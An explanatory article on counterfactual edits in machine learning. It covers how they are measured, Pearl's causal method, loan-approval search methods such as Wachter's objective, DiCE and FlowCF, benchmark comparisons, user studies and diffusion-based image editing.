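# Counterfactual edits to text, tables and images, and how to tell whether only the chosen feature changed

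## What a counterfactual edit is and how it is judged

A counterfactual edit is a copy of a model's input that differs from the original in one chosen feature, or only by as much as it takes to change the model's output. The input may be a row in a table, an image or a text. Researchers use such pairs to explain predictions, to test models for bias and to measure what a model responds to. Take a nine-word restaurant review with a typing error in it:

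> The food at this restarant was awful, truly awful.

An editor who wants the opposite sentiment could write either of these:

> The food at this restarant was superb, truly superb.

> The food at this restaurant was superb.

Both copies praise the food. The longer one, the plain edit, replaces two words and keeps everything else, including the typing error. The shorter one, the tidied edit, also corrects the spelling and drops two words, which removes some of the emphasis. If a model scores the tidied edit higher than the original, we can't tell from that pair whether the praise, the corrected spelling or the shorter length raised the score.

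### Two purposes under one name

Some researchers want the smallest change that flips a prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values are as close to the old ones as possible. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn that they would have been approved if their income had been $10,000 higher.

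Others choose the feature first and then observe what the model does. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) opens with a well-known experiment of this kind on people. Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent science faculty identical résumés for a lab manager's job, some under the name "John" and some under "Jennifer", and the faculty favoured John. Because the experimenters had chosen to vary the name, equal treatment would also have been a finding.

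The same edit can therefore succeed for one purpose and be useless for the other. A search for the smallest edit that flips a prediction may change any feature. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) leaves such methods out of its tests because a user who asks what happens when one named feature rises learns nothing from an edit that reached a higher prediction by changing other features. Wachter and colleagues note that if the nearest edit changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. Race may still have mattered even if that edit leaves it unchanged. Fairness tests also reverse the criterion for success, since a fair model's decision should stay the same when the edit changes race or sex.

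### The measures

Call the original *x*, the edit *x′* and the model under study *f*.

*Validity* means that *f* gives the edit the desired prediction. The share of edits that manage this is the flip rate. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, a benchmark for text edits, compute it as

FR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(x′ᵢ)],

where the bracket counts 1 for each pair whose labels differ. They add the average rise in the target label's probability, because an edit can come close to the boundary without crossing it.

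*Effectiveness* is whether the edit gave the target feature, here the sentiment, the value the editor asked for. It does not depend on *f*. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls effectiveness typically the hardest property to measure without bias, since ideally an oracle would measure it. In practice, researchers use a referee model, a separate predictor of the feature, which also makes mistakes.

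*Proximity* is the distance between *x* and *x′*. For tables, a common choice is the sum of absolute differences, Σ|xⱼ − x′ⱼ|. For text, it is often the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or substituted. *Sparsity* is the number of features that changed. *NICE* (2021) notes that sparsity is itself a distance, which makes it a special case of proximity, but an edit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, raising a person's age by 20 years is a sparse edit but a distant one, whereas slightly brightening every pixel of a photograph changes every feature but keeps the result close to the original.

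An edit is *minimal* if no smaller edit would serve its purpose, so whether it is minimal depends on that purpose. Replacing only the first "awful" might be enough to change a classifier's prediction, but the review would then contradict itself.

*Plausibility* means that the edit could have come from the real data. *NICE* describes it as a concept that can't be measured directly, so researchers use proxies. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark for edits to tables, fit a density model to the data and measure how likely the edit is under that model. Nguyen and colleagues use perplexity, which is low when a language model (GPT-2 in their case) assigns high probability to each word given the words before it.

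*Off-target change* is anything the edit altered besides what the editor intended. It has no standard formula. Measuring it requires a list of the features that should have stayed the same and a way to check each one.

Suppose a crude classifier labels a review negative if the review contains more words from a negative list than from a positive list, and positive otherwise. Here are the results for five versions of the review.

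| Edited review ends | Flips the prediction | Sentiment now positive | Words edited | Off-target change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "restarant was superb, truly superb" | yes | yes | 2 | none |
| "restaurant was superb" | yes | yes | 4 | spelling, length, emphasis |
| "restarant was superb, truly awful" | yes | no, mixed | 1 | coherence |
| "restarant was awfull, truly awfull" | yes | no | 2 | spelling |
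| unchanged | no | no | 0 | none |

Four versions have perfect validity, but only two of them praise the food. The misspelled one changes the classifier's label only because "awfull" is on neither list. The unchanged copy has the best proximity score. Perplexity is perhaps the most misleading measure here because, as a measure of plausibility, it can reward off-target changes. The tidied edit would probably score better on it than the plain edit because it corrected the typing error.

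Real methods show the same conflicts. Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every measure, and that the methods making the closest edits could produce examples in regions where real data are scarce. Nguyen and colleagues found that methods with good flip rates and small edits often produced worse text, while a language model with a simple prompt produced good text but did poorly on the counterfactual measures. The conflict can be extreme with images, where a barely visible change may cause a model to assign a picture to an entirely different class, apparently because the altered picture falls just outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the altered example comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

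The measures also don't track what people think of an edit. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 edits to data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven standard measures. Across all the edits, only one measure correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.31). The other six, including sparsity and proximity, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. With 25 to 30 edits per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships within each dataset, but its results give reason to doubt that any of these measures can replace asking people.

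### Why nobody sees the true counterfactual

Statisticians describe the effect of a feature with potential outcomes. For one case, Y(1) is the outcome with the feature switched on and Y(0) the outcome with it switched off. The effect for that case is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is its mean over all cases:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

A patient either takes the drug or does not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. A randomised trial can still estimate the drug's average effect, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it cannot show the effect on any one patient.

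With models the gap sits in an odd place. Anyone can run a model on two inputs and subtract. What is missing is the other input. The diner wrote one review of one bad meal, and the review the same diner would have written of a good one does not exist. Every edit is a guess at that text, and the guess's errors go straight into the estimate. Say a model scores the original 0.2, the plain edit 0.7 and the tidied edit 0.8. If the plain edit is right, sentiment is worth 0.5, and the tidied edit credits sentiment with another 0.1 that belongs to spelling and length. Averaging over thousands of reviews does not help if the editor tidies every time. (There is an argument that any rewording whatever bundles several treatments together; the case of the patient's gender takes it up.)

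Even without the true counterfactual, researchers can test for properties it must have. Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, take three from the theory of causal models. Effectiveness requires that the edited feature take the value it was set to. Composition requires that setting a feature to the value it already has changes nothing. Reversibility, in practice, requires that changing a feature and then changing it back recovers the original. The last two are weaker tests than they look because, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, a model that always returns the original image unchanged gets perfect scores on both.

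### Abduction, action, prediction

To say what the missing case would have looked like, one needs a theory of how its features hang together. A structural causal model supplies one. It is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise term stands for everything about the case that the equations leave out. A toy model of a working life could have a single equation:

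experience = age − 22 + U.

Suppose a woman of 30 has five years of work experience, and we want to know what her record would look like if she were 20 years older. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described three steps for computing the answer.

1. Abduction: infer the noise behind this case. From 5 = 30 − 22 + U it follows that U = −3; she spent three years doing something other than paid work.
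2. Action: set the feature. Her age becomes 50, whatever would otherwise have determined it.
3. Prediction: recompute what follows, with her own noise in place. Her experience is now 50 − 22 − 3 = 25 years.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that this procedure *defines* the counterfactual within a model, and that the answer depends heavily on the model's details, including how the noise enters. In the toy example, the equation experience = U × (age − 22) fits the woman's record just as well, with U = 5/8, but gives her 17.5 years of experience at 50 instead of 25. Her record can't show which equation is right. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) adds two conditions for a unique answer: no hidden common causes, and equations that let one calculate the noise from the observed features.

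### Holding everything else fixed, or letting consequences follow

We can also make the woman 20 years older by changing only her age, so that she is 50 with five years of experience. Both versions keep "all else equal", but in different senses. Wachter and colleagues hold the other variables constant. Pearl's method, as *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) explains, holds the noise terms constant and lets features that depend on age change with it.

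Keeping all other features fixed is suitable for testing whether a model reacts to a feature as such. An employer who wants to know if a screening program penalises age should send it the same CV with two ages. If experience rose along with age, the credit for experience could hide the penalty. However, keeping everything else fixed can produce odd inputs. A 50-year-old with five years of experience is unusual but real, while some other combinations are less realistic. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) gives the example of someone who gains a master's degree without getting any older.

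When a counterfactual edit is meant to show what would happen to a real person, it must also change whatever the chosen feature affects. Karimi and colleagues imagine a bank that approves a loan once salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. With savings fixed, the salary would have to reach $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 in savings, which is enough for approval. Advice that ignored the added savings would put the necessary raise at $25,000 instead of $10,000.

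This choice can determine whether there is any effect to measure. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate artificial CVs from a causal model they designed, in which gender influences a candidate's quality label only through education and its consequences. The effect of gender on the label is therefore zero by construction when these are held fixed, but 0.37 when they are allowed to change with gender, measured as the sum of the absolute changes across the label's classes. They call these intermediate steps mediators, which must be free to vary when estimating the total effect, while confounders, the common causes of the feature and the text, stay fixed.

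Which changes count as off-target also depends on this choice. If satisfied diners write shorter reviews, then the tidied edit's shorter length is a consequence of the better meal, and an editor who lets consequences follow should keep it, though the corrected spelling is harder to justify this way.

### Searching through numbers, pixels and words

A salary can rise by a dollar and a pixel can brighten by a fraction of a shade. Where inputs vary smoothly and the model is differentiable, calculus yields the gradient: for each input number, how fast the output changes as that number rises. A search can then start from the original and take small steps that reduce

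distance(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), y′),

where y′ is the desired prediction and λ sets how much the flip matters compared with staying close. Wachter's objective for loan data, in the next section, is of this type. For images the steps are just as easy to compute but tend to leave the space of real pictures, which is one reason to edit with generative models such as diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in stages.

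Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, since no word is a thousandth of the way from "awful" to "superb". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the nine-word review has about 450,000 one-word substitutions and about 90 billion two-word ones, nearly all of them gibberish. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* that methods built for tables work poorly on text because the space of possible edits is so large and discrete. Edited text must also be grammatical and make sense in context. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, which a gradient search can adjust in small steps, but the result seldom corresponds to a word. Gradients can still help find where to edit by showing which words most affect the current prediction, and a language model can then propose replacements.

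## The smallest change that gets a loan approved

Consider a bank that approves a loan when

0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1 ≥ 0,

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 15 scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the bank turns them down. An income of 50 would have brought the score up to zero. A debt of 10 would have done the same, as would any number of mixtures of the two. To say which change is the smallest, we have to decide how much income counts for as much as a dollar of debt.

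### The objective and the search

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell look for the edit x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared error takes the place of the general loss in the previous section, and λ again weighs it against the distance. For the loan, the desired output y′ is a score of 0. For the distance they suggest

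d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median of how far people's values lie from the median value. If five customers earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 300, the median is 40, the deviations are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 260, and the MAD is 10. The one rich customer hardly matters, whereas the standard deviation of the same incomes is above 100. Dividing by the MAD makes changes cheap in a feature that varies a lot from person to person and expensive in one that barely varies. It fails when more than half of the people share one value, because the MAD is then zero.

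Training a model and searching for an edit are nearly the same computation. In training, an optimiser holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Here it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data:

1. Choose the desired output y′ and a small λ.
2. Start x′ at random values.
3. Compute how the objective changes with each feature of x′, take a small step downhill, and repeat until the objective stops falling.
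4. Raise λ and minimise again, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.
5. Start over from other random values, because the objective may have several low points when the model is a neural network, and keep the best edit found.

Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a standard training algorithm, and report that any optimiser that can train the model seems to work equally well. The other low points can serve as alternative answers.

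Suppose the MADs are 10 for income and 4 for debt. With λ at 2 or below, the best choice is to change nothing, because any change adds more to the distance term than it removes from the error term. At λ = 10, income rises by 8 and the score reaches −0.1. At λ = 100, income rises by 9.8 and the score reaches −0.01. The squared error flattens near the target, so the search always stops slightly short of it. A bank that needs the score to cross the threshold should set the target slightly past it.

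### One large change or several small ones

The table compares three edits that bring the applicant's score to zero. The L1 cost is the sum of the MAD-scaled changes, as in Wachter's distance. The squared cost is the sum of their squares.

| Edit | Income | Debt | L1 cost | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | +10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Debt alone | 0 | −5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Mixture | +6.1 | −1.95 | 1.10 | 0.61 |

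One MAD of extra income adds 0.5 to the score, and one MAD less debt adds 0.4. Under the L1 distance, changing income always raises the score more for the same distance, so the smallest edit changes only income. Under the squared distance, the first small change to any feature adds almost nothing to the distance, and each further change adds more than the last. The smallest edit therefore changes every feature that affects the score at least a little. That gives reasonable advice with two features, but with forty it would give a list of forty small adjustments.

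The scaling matters as much as the squaring. If we just added up the dollar amounts, reducing debt by $5,000 would count as a smaller change than raising income by $10,000.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrate both effects on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. An average student has a predicted score of 0. For one white student with a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a prediction of 0.54, they looked for the smallest change that would lower the prediction to 0. The unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span only a few points, so even a drastic drop added little to the distance. Scaling by the standard deviation gave 3.5 and 33.1, though their formula divides each squared difference by the standard deviation instead of its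 square, so the units don't cancel completely. With the MAD-weighted L1 distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

### When more income brings more debt

All these edits treat income and debt as unrelated. Suppose instead that each extra unit of income brings 0.2 of debt, perhaps because people who earn more take out bigger car loans. A raise of 10 then pushes debt up to 17, and the score is 2.5 − 1.7 − 1 = −0.2, so the bank still refuses the loan even though the applicant got the raise the explanation advised. Each unit of income now adds only 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.03 to the score, two fifths less than before. Income must therefore rise by 0.5 / 0.03 = 16.7, which leaves the applicant earning 56.7 and owing 18.3. In the savings example from Karimi and colleagues, by contrast, the consequences of a raise helped the applicant.

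A structural causal model would supply the missing equation. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave such models out because, they argue, accurate ones are hard to build and hard to explain to the public, and one important use of these edits is to help people check their records for mistakes. Their argument is sound for that use. If a clerk typed 40 when the payslip showed 50, correcting the income doesn't change the debt, so +10 is the right answer. For an applicant who plans to earn more, the right answer is +16.7.

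DANCE, the method in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026), uses a graph of links between features, which an expert can specify or an algorithm can estimate from data. Some links are linear, like the one between income and debt. Others are conditional probabilities that rule out combinations such as a pregnant man. The search penalises edits that break the links. Bobek and colleagues sensibly call these links plausibility constraints and do not present them as a causal model. People who earn 57 may owe more than people who earn 40, but that alone doesn't show that a raise would make this applicant borrow more.

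Even without such links, whether a short answer works depends on the features it doesn't mention. An income of 50 gets the loan approved at a debt of 15 but not at a debt of 20. More generally, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can return, for every model and every input, an answer that lists only new values and guarantees a different decision whatever the remaining features are.

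### Fixed features and whole numbers

The search can leave out features that can't change. If the applicant can't earn more, for example, debt must fall by 5. The search can also limit how far a feature moves. If income can rise only to 45, the smallest edit raises it by 5 and reduces debt by 2.5, for an L1 distance of 1.125.

Whole numbers cause more trouble because gradients require values that vary smoothly. Suppose the bank also deducts 0.2 for each credit card, and the applicant, still at −0.5, holds four. The search might return an edit that closes 2.5 cards. Closing two leaves the score at −0.1, so the applicant must close three to be approved. Because rounding can turn an approval back into a rejection, the rounded edit has to be run through the model again.

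The search can return meaningless values for categories. In the law school data, race is 0 for white students and 1 for black students, but the search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search twice, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer edit. Every black student's edit then changed their race to white, while no white student's edit changed race. For example, one black student would have received an average prediction if they had been white and scored 33.5 on the exam. This is a sign that the network's predictions depended on race. However, the number of runs doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so ten such features would require 1,024 runs.

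### Several answers instead of one

An applicant who can't raise their income has no use for an edit that does only that. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of k edits at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K),

where c₁ to cₖ are the edits and K is a table of similarities with entries Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The determinant of K is high when the edits are far apart and zero when two are identical. For numerical features, DiCE's distance is the average of the MAD-scaled changes. The edits "income +10" and "debt −5" are then 1.125 apart, which gives a similarity of 0.47 and a determinant of 1 − 0.47² = 0.78. The near-duplicates "income +10" and "income +11" get 0.09.

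DiCE also replaces the squared error, which pulls the output towards one exact value. If that value is a probability of 1, the error keeps shrinking as the changes grow, even after the decision has flipped. Mothilal and colleagues instead use a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score), where the score is the model's raw output before it is converted to a probability. This loss reaches zero at a score of 1, or a probability of about 73%. For our applicant, that is still well beyond the threshold. If only income changed, it would have to rise by 30 to bring the loss to zero, though the distance term may stop the search sooner.

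For categories, DiCE gives each option a number between 0 and 1, varies these numbers smoothly with a penalty that makes them add up to 1, and then picks the option with the largest number. It treats every change of category as equally large, whether it is a new job or a doctorate. Users can fix features or restrict them to a range. Finally, DiCE tries to undo small numerical changes, one at a time, as long as the prediction stays flipped.

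When Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, nearly all of its edits were valid and distinct, even at ten edits per person. Wachter and colleagues suggest restarting a search for single edits from random points, but this produced more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. DiCE's edits were farther from the person's original data, since edits that differ from one another can't all be the nearest.

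They also tested whether the edits show how the model behaves near the applicant. To imitate a person guessing from examples, they used a simple classifier that gave each new case the label of whichever was closest, the original or one of the edits. On census data, with four edits per person, it identified nearby cases with the desired outcome better than LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. Its F1 score was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME, where 1 is perfect. The classifier probably does better than a person would, a limitation they acknowledge by leaving the test on people to later work.

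The published examples are less reassuring. One borrower from the lending platform LendingClub earns about $70,000, has a 26-year credit history and holds a grade D loan. All four edits to this borrower's record raise the loan grade, which LendingClub assigns. One edit also shortens the credit history to 23 years, and another lengthens it to 40.

### Adversarial examples and impossible people

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". The computation is the same, and they expect many of the optimisation techniques used in attacks to work for counterfactual explanations too. Unlike an adversarial example, though, a counterfactual explanation is meant to tell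 people something informative.

The nearest edit of an image is often useless because it can spread a tiny change across every pixel. Take a linear score over 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.005 in the helpful direction raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5, as much as our applicant needed. No viewer would notice so small a shift, whereas changing a single pixel can add at most 0.01 to the score. The invisible edit has by far the smaller squared distance than an edit that gets the same increase from a few large pixel changes, but it contains nothing a person would recognise as a reason.

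Tables have fewer features, so tiny changes can't add up in this way, but they share the underlying problem that a model's output is only well founded where it had training data. A neural network might give a high score to a 19-year-old with a 15-year credit history because no such customer exists, so no training example could have corrected the score. If that combination of values is close to the applicant's, the search will find it.

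The smallest change can produce an impossible person. When Mothilal and colleagues checked DiCE's edits to census records, more than a third of those that changed someone's education were infeasible. Most of these raised the person's degree without raising their age. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half of the edits removed the degree. Filtering out such edits afterwards is simple but wasteful, and it can leave an applicant with no edits at all.

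*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) builds the rules into training instead. It penalizes the generator whenever an edit lowers someone's age or adds education without raising their age. On the Adult census dataset, 74.9% of its edits obeyed the age rule, against 11.7% for DiCE in its random-search mode. A separate version, trained on the rule that links education and age, obeyed that rule in 82.9% of cases. About a quarter of the first version's edits still made people younger, because a penalty discourages violations without preventing them. Setting the lowest permitted age to the applicant's current age enforces the age rule every time. Learned penalties are more useful for relationships that nobody can write down as a limit.

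### Keeping edits close to real data

Few people could list every rule that makes a loan application realistic, but a density model can estimate from the data how common each combination of features is. A search can use it in two ways. It can add a penalty for rare combinations to its objective, or it can vary the short codes that a generative model has learned to turn into realistic records, instead of varying the record itself. C-CHVAE, which appears in several of the comparisons below, works the second way. It tries codes further and further from the applicant's own until one produces a record that the bank would approve.

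If customers who earn more also tend to owe more, a density penalty pushes our applicant's edit away from (50, 15) and towards something like (57, 18). That is close to the answer we got from the link between income and debt, but here the edit moves because such customers are common, whatever makes them common.

*DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate search for each applicant. It pairs every training example with its nearest neighbours among real cases that the model puts in the other class, and trains a normalizing flow on these pairs. A normalizing flow is a reversible network that turns random noise into samples from a distribution, here the distribution of nearby approved customers. Once trained, it produces many edits in one pass. Edits for 100 people took about 0.12 seconds, compared with over 1,000 seconds for DiCE. On the Adult data, DiCoFlex's edits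 also changed numerical features far less than DiCE's (an average distance of 0.58 against 5.10) and lay in denser regions of the data.

DiCoFlex imitates real neighbours, who tend to differ from the applicant in many respects at once, so its edits do too. On bank marketing data it changed half of the categorical features, while DiCE changed about a tenth. Instructing DiCoFlex to keep a feature fixed also doesn't guarantee that the feature stays fixed. With an instruction to keep age fixed, age still moved by more than 5% of its range in 7% of edits, compared with 83% without the instruction.

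### FlowCF, step by step

*FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) starts from the same pairs but adds a way to keep features exactly as they were. It needs only the labels the bank's model assigned to the training data. Labels alone provide no gradient, so the method first trains a substitute network to reproduce them.

The first training step is flow matching, which teaches a network to move points from one distribution to another. FlowCF pairs each refused applicant with the ten nearest approved ones. For a pair x₀ and x₁, it picks a random point on the straight line between them and trains the network to predict the displacement x₁ − x₀ from that point. For categorical features, the network predicts the probabilities of the target's categories, since there is nothing halfway between renting and owning a home. A hinge loss like DiCE's, computed on the substitute network, rewards moves that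 flip the decision. Say the approved customers nearest to our applicant earn 52 and owe 13 on average. Because the network minimises squared error, it learns roughly the average displacement, which is +12 for income and −2 for debt.

That edit scores 0.3, so it is valid, but it changes everything. In the second step, FlowCF freezes the flow and trains another network to produce a gate g between 0 and 1 for each feature. The edit becomes

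x′ = (1 − g) · x + g · flow(x),

so that a gate of 0 keeps the original value and a gate of 1 applies the full move. The training loss charges for every open gate, for the size of the moves that pass through, and for failing to flip the decision. Closing the gate for debt gives (52, 15), which scores 0.1 and still wins approval. Closing the gate for income gives (40, 13), which scores −0.3. The income gate therefore stays open and the debt gate closes.

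In the third step, FlowCF freezes the gates and trains the flow again to shorten the remaining move, so that +12 can shrink towards +10. An extra term keeps the flow close to what it learned in the first step. To explain a new case, FlowCF runs both networks once and sets each gate to exactly 0 or 1. A feature that must not change gets a gate of 0, so FlowCF can guarantee that it stays fixed, while DiCoFlex cannot.

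Panagiotou and Ntoutsi tested seven methods on six datasets, with 1,000 cases from each. These are the averages for five of them. The distance is the average change in the numerical features, in standard deviations.

| Method | Valid edits | Numerical features changed | Categorical features changed | Numerical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 86.3% | 100% | not edited | 1.113 |
| DiCE | 100% | 89.3% | 14.5% | 0.957 |
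| C-CHVAE | 90.0% | 100% | 19.6% | 0.763 |
| DiCoFlex | 100% | 95.3% | 41.1% | 0.824 |
| FlowCF | 93.9% | 28.7% | 39.4% | 0.226 |

FlowCF is the only method that leaves most numbers unchanged. Wachter's L1 distance changed every number, even though it should produce sparse edits. This happens because a gradient search rarely reduces a change to exactly zero.

The distance over numerical columns favors FlowCF, though, because it doesn't count changes to categories such as occupation or marital status. On the Adult data, which have four numerical and eight categorical features, FlowCF changed about one number and four categories per person, while DiCE changed about three numbers and almost no categories. DiCE therefore changed fewer features in total on Adult, but FlowCF changed fewer on the other three datasets with both kinds of feature.

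FlowCF produces edits without using the bank's model, so it can't detect when an edit fails. On credit card defaults, 16% of its edits failed. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi computed the other scores only on valid edits, which can favour a method that fails on the hardest cases.

They also report no measure of plausibility. The first step aims at the average of ten real approved customers, which may not resemble any of them. The gates then combine some of the applicant's old values with some new ones. If the flow adds a degree and ten years of age, but the age gate closes, the result is again an applicant who has gained a degree without getting older. Flow matching gives the edits a realistic direction, but we would need a separate test to know how many of the edited applicants are realistic.

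### Fourteen methods under the same conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare. DiCE changed 56% of the categorical features in the Adult data in the DiCoFlex experiments, but only 1% in the FlowCF experiments. One likely reason is that in the DiCoFlex experiments, DiCE was asked for up to 100 diverse edits per person and ten were drawn at random, which suits its design for diversity but puts it at a disadvantage when it is judged on small changes.

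The CEL benchmark by Furman and colleagues removes such differences by giving 14 methods the same data, models and measures. Thirteen of its 18 datasets are for classification, and the other five are for predicting a number. Each method explains a logistic regression and a small neural network on the classification datasets, and a linear regression and a neural network on the others. Each dataset is split into training and test data in five different ways. To measure plausibility, Furman and colleagues fit a separate normalizing flow to each predicted class and use the one for the desired class.

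The trade-offs were clearest among the methods that explain one case at a time:

| Method | Did well on | Did poorly on |
|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE, PPCEF | validity, plausibility | number of features changed |
| CADEX | distance | plausibility |
| DiCE | number of features changed | plausibility |
| CEGP | number of features changed | speed |
| SACE | staying near real data | distance |

PPCEF uses a density model in its search, and SACE builds its edits from real cases. CADEX and DiCE look for changes that are small or few, without using a density model. Each method did well on the measures it was designed to optimise, so a bank has to decide which of these measures matter to it before choosing one. Run times ranged from under a second for Wachter's method to over 470 seconds for CEGP.

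Wachter's method, the oldest of the group, did best on the datasets with a numerical target, where the task was to raise the prediction by a fifth of its range. Its only competitor there, CEARM, was about equally accurate but took nine times as long and produced less plausible edits.

CEL also includes methods that search for one piece of advice for everybody. AReS, which searches for a single fixed change for the whole population, succeeded for only 17% of people in the Adult data. Methods that fix only the direction of the change (for example, "earn more") and let its size vary from person to person achieved almost perfect validity.

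### What people thought of the edits

These measures are all automatic, but Liedeker and colleagues, whose overall result appeared in the previous section, also asked people to rate edits. They generated the edits with CEGP, grouped them by their scores on the automatic measures, and sampled from every group. Each participant saw 12 edits as tables with the changes highlighted, and rated whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. This produced 2,004 sets of ratings, about 24 per edit.

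The trust score was the only measure that tracked overall quality. It divides the edit's distance from real examples of the nearest other class by its distance from real examples of its new class. The smallest possible change tends to score badly because it barely crosses the boundary between classes.

The correlations were weak overall but stronger, and conflicting, within some datasets. For mushrooms, where the model predicted whether a species was poisonous, larger edits went with lower ratings (correlations between −0.38 and −0.64), which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity levels, ratings rose with measures of how varied and comprehensive the changes were (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly with the ratings.

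The direction of these preferences is less certain than their strength. The questionnaire used 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If the ratings weren't reversed, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred the larger edits.

Combining the measures did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures with five kinds of prediction model. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average rating. Linear regression averaged −1.25, and random forests, the most successful kind, averaged −0.47. In the results they show in detail, for satisfaction with the heart disease edits, the best combination used three measures and reached 0.33. Adding more measures lowered the score.

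The edits themselves may partly explain this. They all came from one method, and their overall ratings differed little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale. Individual raters also agreed poorly. With so little difference between the edits, even a good measure would have had trouble predicting which ones people liked. A study that mixed CADEX's close edits with SACE's distant but realistic ones would be a fairer test of whether people care about the difference.

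## Changing one attribute of an image with a diffusion model

A photograph has no single field for smiling, as a loan record does for income. A smile involves thousands of pixels, which also show the person's age and the light in the room. A diffusion model can learn from labelled pictures what each attribute (the usual word for a feature of an image) looks like. An editor can then change one label and have the model generate the pixels, but other attributes tend to change too.

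### From a photograph to noise and back

Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling pictures. The training program takes a picture x₀, draws random noise ε and mixes the two:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε.

As t rises, αₜ falls from 1 (a clean picture) to about 0 (almost pure noise). A network receives the noisy picture, the step t and the picture's attributes, and learns to predict the noise. It can then generate new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise step by step.

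To edit an existing photograph, we first need the noise from which the model would have generated it. DDIM inversion finds this noise, at least approximately. DDIM stands for denoising diffusion implicit model, a version of the method that adds no fresh randomness on the way down, so it can also run upwards. The whole edit follows Pearl's three steps:

1. Abduction: give the network the photograph and its true attributes. Use the predicted noise to estimate the clean picture, mix the estimate with the same noise at the next higher level, and repeat until only noise remains.
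2. Action: change one attribute, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling", and update any attributes that depend on it.
3. Prediction: denoise from the noise found in step 1, but give the network the new attributes.

For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and there are two noise levels, α = 0.64 and α = 0.36. If the network predicts a noise of 1 every time it is given "not smiling", the pixel goes to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 and then to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. Denoising with the same prediction restores the original brightness, (1.1 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.6 = 0.5. If the network instead predicts 0.9 when given "smiling", the pixel brightens to (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.6 ≈ 0.63. A pixel whose predicted noise is the same for both prompts returns to its original brightness.

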